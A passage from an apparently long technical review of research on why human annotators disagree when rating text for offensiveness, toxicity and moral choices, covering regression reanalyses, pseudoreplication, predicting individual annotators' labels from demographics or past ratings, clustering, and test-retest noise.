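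## Four datasets reanalysed with item features and annotator traits together

Most of the studies so far relate ratings to annotators' traits and either treat the items as interchangeable or sort them into a few broad kinds. Maurer and colleagues also measured the wording of every item. They fitted the same type of regression, with wording, annotator traits and their interactions as predictors, to POPQUORN, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, D3CODE and the comments from Kumar and colleagues.

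### How the model works

Maurer and colleagues used a program to compute up to 327 numerical features of each text, such as its readability, its share of nouns and how many of its words express fear or uncertainty. They added counts of slurs and insults from published word lists. They then grouped strongly correlated features and kept one from each group, which left 113 for POPQUORN.

In simplified form, the model for annotator *j*'s rating of item *i* is

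xᵢⱼ = μ + βFᵢ + γTⱼ + δFᵢTⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Fᵢ stands for the item's wording features, and Tⱼ for the annotator's traits and pairs of traits, such as being both older and conservative. The product FᵢTⱼ lets a feature affect some annotators more than others. The terms uᵢ and vⱼ are random intercepts for the item and the annotator. In terms of the rating sum, βFᵢ + uᵢ is the item effect, γTⱼ + vⱼ is annotator severity, and δFᵢTⱼ is the part of the interaction that the recorded features and traits capture. The rest of the interaction is in eᵢⱼ, along with noise.

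Maurer and colleagues give the number of candidate effects as up to 5,264, although their appendix lists 455 for POPQUORN and 1,652 for the largest model. Even with 455, an ordinary regression would produce about 23 significant results by chance. They therefore used a horseshoe prior, which assumes before seeing the data that most effects are close to zero. For any coefficient θₖ, it is

θₖ ~ Normal(0, τ²λₖ²)

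All the coefficients share the overall width τ, which pulls them towards zero. Each coefficient also has its own width λₖ, which can become very large if the data strongly support an effect. Piironen and Vehtari (2017), in *Sparsity information and regularization in the horseshoe and other shrinkage priors*, added a limit so that even the largest coefficients shrink a little.

The more uncertain an estimate is, the more it shrinks. Suppose the combined width τλₖ is 0.05 and the estimate before shrinkage is 0.20. With a standard error of 0.02, the estimate shrinks only to 0.17, but with a standard error of 0.16 it shrinks to 0.02. Maurer and colleagues say that an effect "survives" if its 90% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 90% probability under the model, excludes zero.

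### What survived

| Dataset | Comments | Annotators | Wording alone | Traits alone | Pairs of traits | Wording with a trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | 1,500 | 262 | 5 | None | None | 2 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 3,556 | 1,385 | 11 | None | 1 | 3 |
| D3CODE, two halves | 4,402 | 4,309 | None | Care, in both halves | 4 | About 40% of survivors |
| Kumar and colleagues, three subsets | 97,489 | 10,958 | None in two or more subsets | 2 attitudes to the comment, in all three | 6, in at least two subsets | None in two or more subsets |

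The comment and annotator counts exclude anything removed by filtering. The last row gives the counts for the whole corpus, but the three subsets together cover only about 16% of it.

In POPQUORN, the surviving wording features include counts of negative words, hateful words, and names of nationalities and religious or political groups. Comments with many words for moral failings got lower offensiveness ratings, apparently because their writers were often objecting to something on moral grounds or being ironic. One of the two interactions is between hateful words and annotators' age. Hateful words made little difference to younger annotators' ratings, but raised ratings more the older the annotators were. The other is between annotators' gender and the number of people a comment names.

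In the Measuring Hate Speech data, age had no average effect on ratings, but it mattered in combination with politics. Older conservatives gave lower hate speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. One of the three interactions with wording, the one between being Hindu and words that the software could not classify, probably arose by chance from which annotators received which comments. Maurer and colleagues found that more Hindu annotators happened to receive comments with such words and tended to rate them as not hateful.

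For D3CODE, the reanalysis split the annotators at random into two halves with similar traits and fitted the model to each. Annotators who scored higher on the moral foundation of care gave higher ratings in both halves, so the link is unlikely to be a coincidence of one sample. It could still come from a habit of choosing high numbers on any scale. Women gave higher ratings to comments with words related to prostitution, many of which are insults aimed at women. No wording feature by itself predicted ratings in both halves, perhaps because D3CODE's comments differ little in their average ratings.

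About half of the surviving D3CODE effects recurred in the other half of the annotators. With hundreds of candidates, this much overlap can't be chance. The effects that did not recur could be false, or real but too weak to survive in both halves. The effects in both halves also come from the same comments, so they may not hold for others. If only a few comments contain words related to prostitution, the result shows that women object more to those comments, but not necessarily to other comments with such words.

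The datasets' detailed results have little in common. Negative wording was the only variable that still predicted disagreement by itself in both POPQUORN and Measuring Hate Speech, which differ in their questions, comments and annotators.

### Why POPQUORN's group differences disappeared

No annotator trait survived in POPQUORN, which conflicts with the dataset's original analysis. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) had 262 people rate Reddit comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5. The annotators matched the US population in age, sex and race, and each rated 50 comments. Pei and Jurgens reported that Black annotators gave higher ratings than every other racial group, that people over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged people, and that non-binary people gave lower ratings than men and women. Their regression had a random intercept for each comment but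 not for each annotator.

In a small example, two older and two younger annotators each rate 50 equally offensive comments. The older annotators' average ratings are 3.0 and 2.2, and the younger annotators' are 2.5 and 1.9, so the older group's average is 0.4 higher. Each annotator's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.

| | Every rating counted as independent | Every annotator counted as independent |
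|---|---|---|
| Observations per group | 100 | 2 |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| p-value | 0.008 | 0.51 |
| Standard error with 500 comments each | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Two people per age group are far too few to separate age from personal severity, even though the first column makes the age difference look well established. One of the older annotators is more lenient than one of the younger ones. Having these four people label more comments would measure their severity more precisely, but would add no information about other older or younger people.

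Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, compares this mistake to measuring one person's height ten times and treating the results as ten people's heights. In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, 12% of the papers contained the mistake and another 36% may have contained it.

In an appendix, Maurer and colleagues repeated Pei and Jurgens' regression with and without an intercept for each annotator. They used an ordinary regression for both versions, so the horseshoe prior can't have caused the change. The table shows some of the results, with standard errors in brackets.

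| Groups compared | Comment intercepts only | p | Comment and annotator intercepts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Asian | 0.18 (0.04) | <0.001 | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.24 |
| Hispanic and Asian | −0.41 (0.08) | <0.001 | −0.40 (0.28) | 0.16 |
| White and Asian | −0.11 (0.04) | 0.005 | −0.10 (0.13) | 0.46 |
| Non-binary people and men | −0.23 (0.06) | <0.001 | −0.23 (0.21) | 0.29 |
| Aged 25–29 and over 65 | −0.30 (0.04) | <0.001 | −0.30 (0.16) | 0.06 |
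| Aged 60–64 and over 65 | 0.20 (0.05) | <0.001 | 0.19 (0.18) | 0.29 |

The estimated differences hardly change, but their standard errors become about 3.6 times as large. Of the 16 trait coefficients, 14 are significant in the first version and none in the second. If standard errors are 3.6 times too small, a trait with no effect would appear significant about 58% of the time.

The size of the correction also shows how much the annotators differ in severity. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives a standard formula for how much the variance of an estimate grows when observations come in clusters:

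1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of ratings per annotator, and ρ is the share of the disagreement that comes from annotators' severity. In POPQUORN, n is 50 and the standard error is 3.6 times as large, so ρ is about 0.24. Severity that the recorded traits don't explain therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the disagreement, compared with more than 40% in DICES and D3CODE.

### What the correction leaves uncertain

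A difference that is no longer significant may still exist. The 95% interval for Black and Asian annotators runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, so it includes both no difference and a difference of half a point on a five-point scale.

The choice of comparison group also affects precision. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 79% of POPQUORN's White, Black and Asian annotators are White, 13% are Black and 8% are Asian. The table compares every racial group with Asian annotators, of whom there are only about 20, so comparing Black and White annotators directly is more precise. With annotator intercepts, the estimated gap between them is 0.29, and the group sizes imply a standard error of about 0.11 and a p-value of about 0.01. This is moderate evidence of a difference, weakened by the number of other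 possible comparisons.

Even if the gap is real, it accounts for less than 1% of the disagreement. It may also reflect how people use rating scales. In a separate POPQUORN task, Black annotators rated emails 0.19 points more polite than Asian annotators did, on another five-point scale. A tendency to choose higher numbers would produce both results.

Pei and Jurgens used the same kind of regression for politeness, again with 50 emails per annotator and no annotator intercepts. They found that people with a college degree rated emails 0.15 lower than people with only a high school education, with a standard error of 0.015. If annotator severity affects politeness ratings as much as offensiveness ratings, the correct standard error would be about 0.05, and the difference would still be significant. Adding annotator intercepts would therefore not necessarily remove every group effect.

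Another result about race can be explained more simply by the number of annotators per comment. White annotators' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with the comments' offensiveness scores from an earlier dataset, compared with about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators. Pei and Jurgens infer that the earlier annotators were probably mostly White. But POPQUORN has about seven White annotators per comment and only about one Black annotator. Even if the two groups had the same views, noise from having fewer ratings would lower the expected correlation for Black annotators to about 0.4 to 0.5.

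*Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) also found a trait effect that did not withstand a stricter analysis. It included annotator intercepts from the start and initially found a significant effect of gender, but the effect was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

### When one judgment explains another

In all three subsets of the comments from Kumar and colleagues, the only traits that remained on their own were whether the annotator was happy to see the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Maurer and colleagues conclude that such attitudes may explain more of the variation than broad demographic traits.

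These answers change from comment to comment, so they are not traits in the usual sense. The survey asked annotators how toxic they found a comment and then, with the comment still on the screen, whether they would want to see it and whether it should be allowed online. Anyone who has just called a comment extremely toxic is likely to want it removed, so the later answers mostly measure the same reaction as the toxicity rating. They are still partly distinct from it, since about 30% of participants never favoured removing any comment, including some who had rated one as extremely toxic.

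Including them also hides the effects of real traits. Suppose religious annotators call 40 of every 100 comments toxic, other annotators call 20 toxic, and everyone wants to remove exactly the comments they call toxic. Adding religion to a model that already includes whether each annotator wants a comment removed would not improve its predictions, even though religious annotators call twice as many comments toxic. This could also explain why no wording feature survived consistently, because a request for removal already reflects what the comment says.

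The reanalysis therefore doesn't contradict Kumar and colleagues' finding that religious and LGBTQ+ annotators rate more comments as toxic. Kumar and colleagues also avoided the mistake in the POPQUORN regression, because they counted each person's toxic verdicts and included a term that widens the standard errors when people differ more than chance would predict. Their standard errors are small mainly because they had so many participants.

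### Effects on ratings and effects on disagreement

Most of the surviving effects in POPQUORN and Measuring Hate Speech concern wording alone. This doesn't mean that wording causes most of the disagreement, because βFᵢ in the regression is part of the item effect, which is the same for everyone who rates the item.

A model can test whether certain words make an item hard only if it lets the spread of ratings vary with wording, for example by giving comments with more hateful words a larger residual variance. Maurer and colleagues assume the same residual variance for every comment, so only their interactions between wording and traits bear directly on who disagrees about what. There are two of these interactions in POPQUORN and three in Measuring Hate Speech, including the one that is probably an accident.

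The number of surviving effects is also a poor guide to their importance, because the model estimates some kinds of effect more precisely than others. Precision depends mainly on the number of annotators for trait effects, the number of comments for wording effects, and the number of ratings for interactions. For POPQUORN, a rough calculation gives standard errors of 0.035, 0.02 and 0.009 respectively, with predictors on a common scale. An interaction could therefore survive while explaining only a few hundredths of a per cent of the disagreement, and a trait that explained ten times as much could easily be missed. The horseshoe prior makes this worse by shrinking uncertain effects the most. Maurer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is conservative and that using subsets of the data may have hidden some effects.

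Repeated judgments by the same annotator can also distort estimates of interactions. Suppose two of the older annotators in a study react strongly to slurs, for reasons unrelated to age. Each judges many comments with slurs, and a model that treats these reactions as independent can produce a spurious age difference in sensitivity to slurs. An annotator intercept doesn't prevent this, because it adjusts only for a person's overall severity. A random slope addresses the problem by giving each annotator a separate sensitivity to slurs. Maurer and colleagues left out random slopes because the computation was infeasible. Their final models already took a total of 58 days to run.

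Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, simulated this situation with 24 participants and no true interaction. Models without random slopes produced a significant interaction in 17% of cases when each participant gave four responses per condition, and in 40% when each gave 16. With random slopes, the rate was about 6%. The horseshoe prior should prevent some of these errors, but the interaction between age and hateful words needs to be tested with random slopes before anyone relies on it. At least in DICES, individual differences in sensitivity to harmful content mattered much more than racial differences.

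The model can also miss interactions that its features don't describe. The features count kinds of words, but they don't record which group a comment attacks or whether the writer approves of the view expressed. The earlier finding that Black annotators are harsher on comments targeting Black people could appear only through words that are common in such comments.

Wang and colleagues looked for interactions without relying on word counts. They calculated how far each demographic group's ratings of a comment differed from the overall average, after accounting for the group's usual severity or leniency. They then had language models reason about how that group would react to the comment and predict the direction of the remaining difference. The best method beat chance by less than four percentage points. Some of the wrong predictions must be due to noise, since a group's average could come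 from as few as five people, but the result gives no sign of large, easily recognisable interactions across most comments.

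## Whether knowing an annotator's group helps predict their labels

A group difference in a regression may be a coincidence among the annotators who were hired, so a stricter test is whether it helps predict the labels of new annotators. If older people judge comments differently from younger people, a model that learns this from some annotators should predict the labels of older annotators it hasn't seen better than a model given only the text.

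Researchers have compared three kinds of input for models that predict labels. A model given only the text can learn the item effect, such as which comments most people find toxic. Adding annotators' traits lets it also learn group effects and interactions between groups and items. Adding an annotator's ID number or past labels lets it learn how severely that person judges and what they in particular object to. An ID number doesn't help predict a new annotator's labels, as with the Reddit users in Scruples, but past labels help with anyone who has already judged a few items.

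The results also depend on whether the researchers test the model on new items or new annotators. When only the items are new, the model has already learned from other labels by the same annotators. Only a test on new annotators can show that a group pattern extends beyond the people in the training data, because the model then has to rely on what it learned about other people with similar traits.

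### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a pattern in group averages also describes individuals. The sociologist W. S. Robinson analysed it in 1950. Suppose that strict annotators call 80% of comments toxic and lenient ones call 10% toxic, and that half of the women on a large panel are strict, compared with 30% of the men.

| Annotators | Comments they call toxic | Best guess for any comment | How often the guess is right |
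|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 45% | Not toxic | 55% |
| Men | 31% | Not toxic | 69% |
| Strict annotators | 80% | Toxic | 80% |
| Lenient annotators | 10% | Not toxic | 90% |

A study of a few hundred people would easily detect the 14-point gap between women and men. But if we pick one woman and one man at random, she is stricter in 35% of cases, he is stricter in 15%, and they are equally strict in the other 50%. Knowing an annotator's gender doesn't help us guess their labels, because "not toxic" is the best guess for both women and men. With equal numbers of each, that guess is right 62% of the time. Knowing whether the annotator is strict raises accuracy to 86%.

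Knowing an annotator's gender does slightly improve the predicted probabilities. Cross-entropy, where lower is better, is 0.664 with no information about the annotator, 0.654 with gender and 0.395 with strictness, so gender gives about 4% of the improvement that strictness gives. A real group effect this small may not show up in scores such as accuracy and F1, which count only the model's final guess.

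### Real groups against random groups

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adding annotators' traits improves a model that is already given their identities. The study used 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 of the annotators Kumar and colleagues had recruited, and reduced the five-point ratings to toxic or not toxic.

Their baseline was a neural network with a shared part that processes the comment, based on the language model RoBERTa, and a separate output layer for each annotator. In a second version, they added a layer for each demographic group, so that all women, for example, shared one layer. In a third, they kept these layers but shuffled annotators among the groups at random, as a control, because a larger network may do better even if the groups don't help predict labels.

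They ran the comparison separately for gender, age, education and sexual orientation. In each case, they tested the models on comments that the annotators had not labelled in the training data. The table shows macro F1 for some of the groups.

| Group | No group layers | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
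| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| Aged 65 or over | 63.3 | 64.7 | 62.8 |

Real groups raised the score for 18- to 24-year-olds by one point, but random groups raised it slightly more. The results for the oldest annotators and for non-binary people are noisy because those groups have only 119 and 23 people. Orlikowski and colleagues repeated each comparison on 12 test sets, and after correction no group showed a significant difference in more than two of them. They conclude that modelling these traits explicitly does not significantly improve predictions.

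This is weak evidence against group effects, because all three versions already had an output layer for each annotator. The average annotator had about 17 ratings in the training data. If severity makes up a quarter of the disagreement, as in POPQUORN, the average of 17 ratings captures about 85% of the variation in severity (17 × 0.25 / (1 + 16 × 0.25)). Traits could help explain only the remaining 15%, so we would expect little gain even if groups differed moderately. The four traits also left out religion, which Kumar and colleagues had found to be one of the strongest predictors in this dataset.

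### Familiar and new annotators

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested predictions for new annotators as well as familiar ones. They combined DICES-350, POPQUORN's ratings of offensiveness and politeness, and two sets of tweets rated for intimacy and sentiment, totaling 2,614 annotators and 147,297 labels. They trained Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model, to predict each person's label. They used age, gender, race and education, which all five datasets record.

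| Added to the text | New texts, familiar annotators | Familiar texts, new annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | Small gain in F1 | Negligible |
| ID number | Much larger gain | Negligible |
| Traits and ID number | About the same as ID number alone | Negligible |

Traits help predict the labels of annotators the model has already seen, but not those of new ones. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that this is because a full list of traits often identifies a single annotator. In the offensiveness data, 17 annotators are white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one is an Asian man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree. The model can link that man's personal habits to his description and appear to have learned something about Asian men.

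Orlikowski and colleagues checked this by comparing annotators who had a unique combination of traits with those who had one of the most common combinations. Adding traits improved predictions mainly for the unique annotators, with no consistent gain for the others. Another possible explanation they mention is that people with rare profiles have had experiences that affect their judgments more, but the lack of any gain for new annotators fits the first explanation better.

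ID numbers helped most on texts with high disagreement, where they brought the predicted spread of ratings closer to the actual one. We would expect this if lasting differences between annotators cause much of the disagreement. The benefit may be inflated for DICES because its training and test sets contain 123 annotators, apparently including the 19 that Aroyo and colleagues had removed. Some of those 19 gave every conversation the same label, which is easy to predict from an ID number.

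### A model built around demographics

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* argues that earlier models had the wrong structure for learning group patterns. Its model, DEM-MoE, turns the text, the annotator's identity and the annotator's traits into lists of numbers. A small network uses all three to choose two or three subnetworks, called "experts", from a larger set. Each chosen expert produces a rating, and the model takes a weighted average of these ratings. Annotators with similar traits can therefore share experts.

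The five test datasets were DICES-350, POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings, Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings of comments, and a new set of ratings of doctors' communication with patients. DEM-MoE had the lowest error for every demographic breakdown of the toxicity ratings and for nearly every breakdown of the offensiveness and doctor ratings. On politeness it at best tied with other models, and on DICES a fine-tuned Llama model did best. The paper presents these gains in charts and significance tests rather than a table of scores.

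DICES also has the weakest demographic signal of the five datasets. Its largest trait coefficient is 0.56, compared with 1.35 to 2.53 for the others. The DICES scale has half the range of the others, but doubling 0.56 to allow for this gives 1.12, which is still the lowest.

The researchers held back items for testing, and in four of the datasets between 85% and 92% of annotators appeared in both the training and test data. Only the toxicity data had a lower overlap, at 40%, so its results are the best evidence that the gains extend to new people.

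Even DEM-MoE's gains can't be attributed to demographics alone. Jury Learning, an older model, receives the same three kinds of input but did much worse on toxicity, so model structure matters a great deal by itself. Shuffling the traits among annotators, as in the 2023 study, would show how much of DEM-MoE's advantage depends on the traits being correct.

In a separate analysis of new annotators, DEM-MoE did about as well as the other models or better. But this analysis averaged the predictions for each item before scoring them. A model can predict an item's average rating well without predicting which annotators will rate it higher.

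Llama succeeded on DICES when given annotators' traits without their ID numbers, but the traits may again have worked partly as ID numbers. The 123 annotators had 48 combinations of traits among them, and 85% of annotators were familiar. Llama's success is therefore not clear evidence that traits themselves are informative.

*When the Majority Is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) found that annotators' traits improved predictions of their individual ratings, while their ID numbers made the predictions worse than using the text alone. *Jury Learning* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) also found that group information improved predictions on Kumar and colleagues' comments, but the comparison was with a model that predicts one merged label for everyone. Adding annotators' individual identities improved the predictions substantially further.

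### Predicting from a few past labels

Past labels allow a fairer comparison between group and individual information, because they can be used for new annotators. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, trained models on half of the annotators in each dataset and tested them on the other half. For each test annotator, they set aside some ratings as information about the person and predicted the rest. They measured how useful each kind of information was by how much it reduced cross-entropy:

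usable information = cross-entropy with text alone − cross-entropy with text and information about the annotator

In the invented example, this measure gives gender a value of 0.010 and strictness a value of 0.269, so it can detect group effects too small to change which label the model predicts.

Past ratings significantly improved predictions on all four larger datasets, including DICES-990 and a sample of comments from Kumar and colleagues' toxicity dataset. Demographics gave small, insignificant gains on those two, even though the toxicity sample had 18 demographic variables. But demographics helped a great deal on a survey of Americans' political opinions, where they were more useful than the short descriptions of people's values that the method is named after.

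A language model writes these descriptions, called value profiles, by reading some of a person's ratings and summarizing the values they suggest, such as tolerance for profanity. The profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the ratings. Combining profiles with demographics generally worked best, so demographics may add information that a few ratings don't reveal.

### Groups found from the labels themselves

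If recorded traits miss the real divisions between annotators, researchers can look for groups in the labels instead. Sorensen and colleagues chose a small number of value profiles and assigned each annotator the profile that best predicted some of their ratings. On DICES, two profiles kept 60% of the usable information, more than grouping people by country did. Eight profiles worked about as well as giving each person a separate one.

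The clusters match known traits in one dataset but not the other. In the political survey, one cluster was made up mostly of liberals and another almost entirely of conservatives, although the method had no data on people's politics. In DICES, every recorded demographic group was spread almost evenly across four clusters.

The DICES clusters predicted further ratings by people whose data had not been used to form them, so they are unlikely to be artifacts of the training data. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that most annotators may fall into a few "modes". But one profile describes people with a high tolerance for offensive language and the other describes people who react strongly to it, so the two seem to differ along a single scale of severity.

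The success of two clusters is not evidence that there are two kinds of annotator, because a continuous scale would give much the same result. If severity follows a bell curve, with no separate types of annotator, dividing people into a strict half and a lenient half preserves 2/π, or 64%, of the variance in severity. The best division into eight groups preserves about 97%. The match with 60% is only approximate, because variance and usable information are different measures.

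Belay and colleagues group annotators by how often they agree. Their datasets identify annotators only by anonymous ID numbers, so they can't tell whether the clusters match annotators' traits. They tested the clusters on 15 text datasets labelled for sentiment, emotion or hate speech. In one version, they trained a model on each cluster's labels and combined the models' predictions on new items by vote. The average macro F1 was about 61, compared with 53 for a model trained on majority labels and 52 for a vote among models of individual annotators.

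Some of this advantage comes from majority-label models that failed to train. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, always answering "negative" would score about 23.7, and the majority-label model scored 23.5. The scores for Mozambican Portuguese sentiment and English hate speech also match what a model would get by always giving the most common label. Without these three datasets, the clusters' advantage over majority-label training falls from about nine points to four.

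The remaining four points don't establish that the clusters represent different perspectives. Belay and colleagues scored predictions against the majority label, so predicting which annotators will dissent doesn't improve a model's score. Clusters also give each model more training data than single annotators do, and random clusters would have the same advantage.

Clustering can find groups even in random labels. Suppose 11 annotators, the number in the Nigerian Pidgin data, label ten comments by tossing coins. There are 55 pairs of annotators, and each pair has a 5.5% chance of agreeing on at least eight comments. We should expect about three pairs to seem to share a perspective, and a clustering algorithm will group the two annotators in each. On ten new comments, each of these pairs would agree on only five on average.

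To guard against this, researchers can form the clusters on one half of the items and check on the other half whether members agree more with each other than with outsiders. They can also shuffle the labels among the annotators of each item and repeat the clustering. Shuffling preserves how divided each item is but removes any similarity between annotators that holds across items, so clusters from the real labels should do clearly better than clusters from the shuffled ones.

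### Why traits may fail to predict labels

The simplest explanation is that group effects are weak, as the results of Hu and Collier and of Wang and colleagues suggest. Effects that small could only slightly improve label predictions, even in a model that used annotators' traits perfectly.

Too little data per group can have the same result. Orlikowski and colleagues had 86 people to train on for their test on new annotators in DICES. A group that makes up a fifth of them has about 17 members, and its average severity has a standard error of about a quarter of the standard deviation between individuals. If the group's true average differs from everyone else's by less than that, a model that applies the full observed gap will usually predict new members worse than one that ignores the group. Combinations of traits are even harder to learn, since most have only two or three people.

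Large datasets don't always solve this, because researchers often need several annotators per item and many labels per annotator. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) kept only 4,638 of Kumar and colleagues' 107,620 comments after preprocessing, which included filters of this kind.

The input may also lack the relevant traits, or models may be unable to use the traits they are given. The 2025 tests by Orlikowski and colleagues left out politics and religion and put South Asian and East Asian annotators into one category, although Homan and colleagues had found differences between them. Without training, Llama predicted most kinds of label no better when given the annotator's traits. Only its politeness predictions improved, by about three points of F1.

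The political survey shows that trained models can use respondents' traits to predict their answers when groups differ strongly. But it had about 10,000 respondents and only 77 questions, so a model could learn how liberals and conservatives answer each question. DICES-990 had only 160 annotators, and the toxicity sample had only about two ratings per comment.

For the toxicity ratings, weak group effects are the most likely explanation, because regressions on many thousands of annotators also leave most of the disagreement unexplained. For DICES, the model's failure to predict new annotators' labels rules out only fairly large group effects. To find the smallest effect the model could detect, researchers could add an artificial group difference to the DICES labels and retrain the model, increasing the difference until predictions for new annotators improve.

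## Mistakes, unclear instructions and changes of mind

No trait could predict all of the disagreement, because the same annotator sometimes labels the same item differently on different occasions. This occasion noise can't be measured in most of these datasets, where each person judged each item only once, and researchers rarely collect the repeat labels needed to measure it. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators gave an item the same label when they judged it again.

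### Labelling the same item twice

Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own test, in which sixteen American crowd workers labelled 50 items in each of four tasks and labelled them all again two weeks later. In one task, the workers decided whether tweets that had divided earlier annotators were offensive. They changed 25.6% of their answers on these tweets. Two different workers disagreed only slightly more often, 31.7% of the time. In an earlier 2023 study of hate speech with a similar time between rounds, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran found almost the same rate of change, 25.5%.

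The two rates give an estimate of how much of the disagreement is noise:

noise share = how often one person's two answers differ / how often two people's answers differ

The noise share would be 100% if all annotators were torn over a tweet and answered at random, because the two rates would then be equal. It would be zero if half of them always said yes and the other half always said no, because nobody would change an answer. For the offensive tweets the share is 81%, so lasting differences between annotators, in severity or in reactions to particular tweets, would make up only about a fifth of the disagreement.

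This estimate counts genuine changes of mind as noise, and it comes from only 16 people and 50 tweets. It can't hold for every dataset, because in D3CODE individual severity makes up about 44% of the disagreement and country and region another 6%, which leaves at most about half for noise. However, if people rate all their comments in one sitting, a bad mood that day looks like severity, so noise may make up more than half.

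### Close moral choices

Noise seems to make up a smaller share of disagreement about some moral choices. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) recruited 82 people for the larger of two studies and showed them pairs of imaginary kidney patients who differed in traits such as the years of life they would gain and the time they had spent waiting. Participants chose who should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, in varying layouts to make them harder to recognise.

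For each of these pairs, a person's stability is the share of their answers that went to the patient they chose more often. The table shows the three pairs that Boerstler and colleagues designed to be controversial. The last three columns are estimates from the published averages and standard deviations, assuming 20 answers per person.

| Split between the two patients | Average stability | One person's two answers differ | Two people's answers differ | Noise share |
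|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63–37 | 85.8% | 21% | 47% | 46% |
| 53–47 | 86.4% | 20% | 50% | 41% |
| 72–28 | 87.9% | 18% | 40% | 44% |

Someone who made the choice 20 times by tossing a coin would have a stability of about 59%. On the second pair, participants were split almost evenly, but the average person chose the same patient 86% of the time. The disagreement on that pair is therefore mostly between people who have made up their minds, which single ratings could not have shown. Misclicks explain little of the remaining noise, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

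On the other three repeated pairs, more than 99% of choices favoured the same patient, and stability was also about 99%. So noise is greatest on the items that divide people, and an item can look hard partly because annotators waver in their own choices.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the patients' advantages were more evenly balanced. They were also less stable on pairs that, judging from their other choices, they found close. Keswani and colleagues argue that instability is therefore not just random noise. But random noise would produce the same pattern, because a small random shift changes the answer only when someone is nearly undecided.

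Their evidence of gradual change is more persuasive. They fitted a simple model of each person's choices in each session, and found that the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was weak, at −0.12, but constant noise would not produce it. Some participants also relied on fewer of the patients' traits as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were getting tired or had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer would want to ignore the first kind of change and follow the second, but can't tell which is which from the choices alone.

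People also commonly change their answers to sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether to sacrifice some people to save others. Boerstler and colleagues cite a study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8% to 20% of participants switched sides. Imperfect Cognitions' *how stable are moral judgments* (2022), a blog post about that research, reports that answers to these dilemmas were about as stable as answers to other tests of moral judgment, so the difficulty of the dilemmas doesn't seem to explain the changes.

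### One shared truth or several

Chew and colleagues offer a model that separates noise from other sources of disagreement. In this model, a label depends on the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies, situational noise such as tiredness, and the fit between annotator and item, meaning the annotator's lasting personal reading of that item. These factors resemble the parts of the rating sum, except that difficulty and tendencies here affect how likely a label is to be wrong, not how harsh it is.

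Chew and colleagues applied the model to 500 items from a language inference dataset, in which four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another. This is not a moral judgment, but the dataset is unusual because the annotators also explained their labels. Two months later, they judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing whose it was. The table shows the standard deviations of the random intercepts from three regressions. A larger number means that source accounts for more of the variation.

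| Outcome | Items | Annotators | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label differs from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 | Round of labelling, 0.22 |
| Annotators reject their own earlier label | 0.05 | 1.19 | – |
| A judge accepts a label | 0.97 | Judge, 1.08; author of the label, 0.13 | Pairing of author and judge, 0.48 |

The first regression assumes one shared truth, and the second assumes that each annotator has their own. The third tests which assumption fits better. If there is one truth and some items are difficult, differences between items should far exceed all the others. If annotators have their own truths, differences between people and between pairings should be larger, because some pairs of people will consistently accept each other's reasoning. Chew and colleagues conclude that the assumption of individual truths fits better.

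The estimates don't clearly support this. Items vary about as much as judges do, and about twice as much as pairings. A judge who accepts fewer labels from everyone may just be stricter rather than have a different idea of the truth. In four of the 16 pairings, people judged their own labels, and a tendency to accept one's own reasoning would make pairings vary even if everyone shared the same truth. With only four judges, the 95% interval for their standard deviation would run from roughly 0.6 to 4.

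The results for ambiguous items are better evidence of lasting personal readings. The odds of departing from the consensus were nine times higher on these items, though this is partly circular because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguity from the pattern of annotations. But annotators also stood by their own labels more often on ambiguous items, where the odds that they would later reject them were about a third lower than on other items.

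### Guessing the reason from the text

Asking an expert why annotators disagreed is cheaper than collecting a second round of labels. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (2023), Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues had a linguist assign a reason for the disagreement to each of 2,574 tweets that five annotators had not unanimously rated as offensive or not offensive.

| Main reason | Tweets split 3–2 | Tweets split 4–1 | All |
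|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 66% | 67% | 66% |
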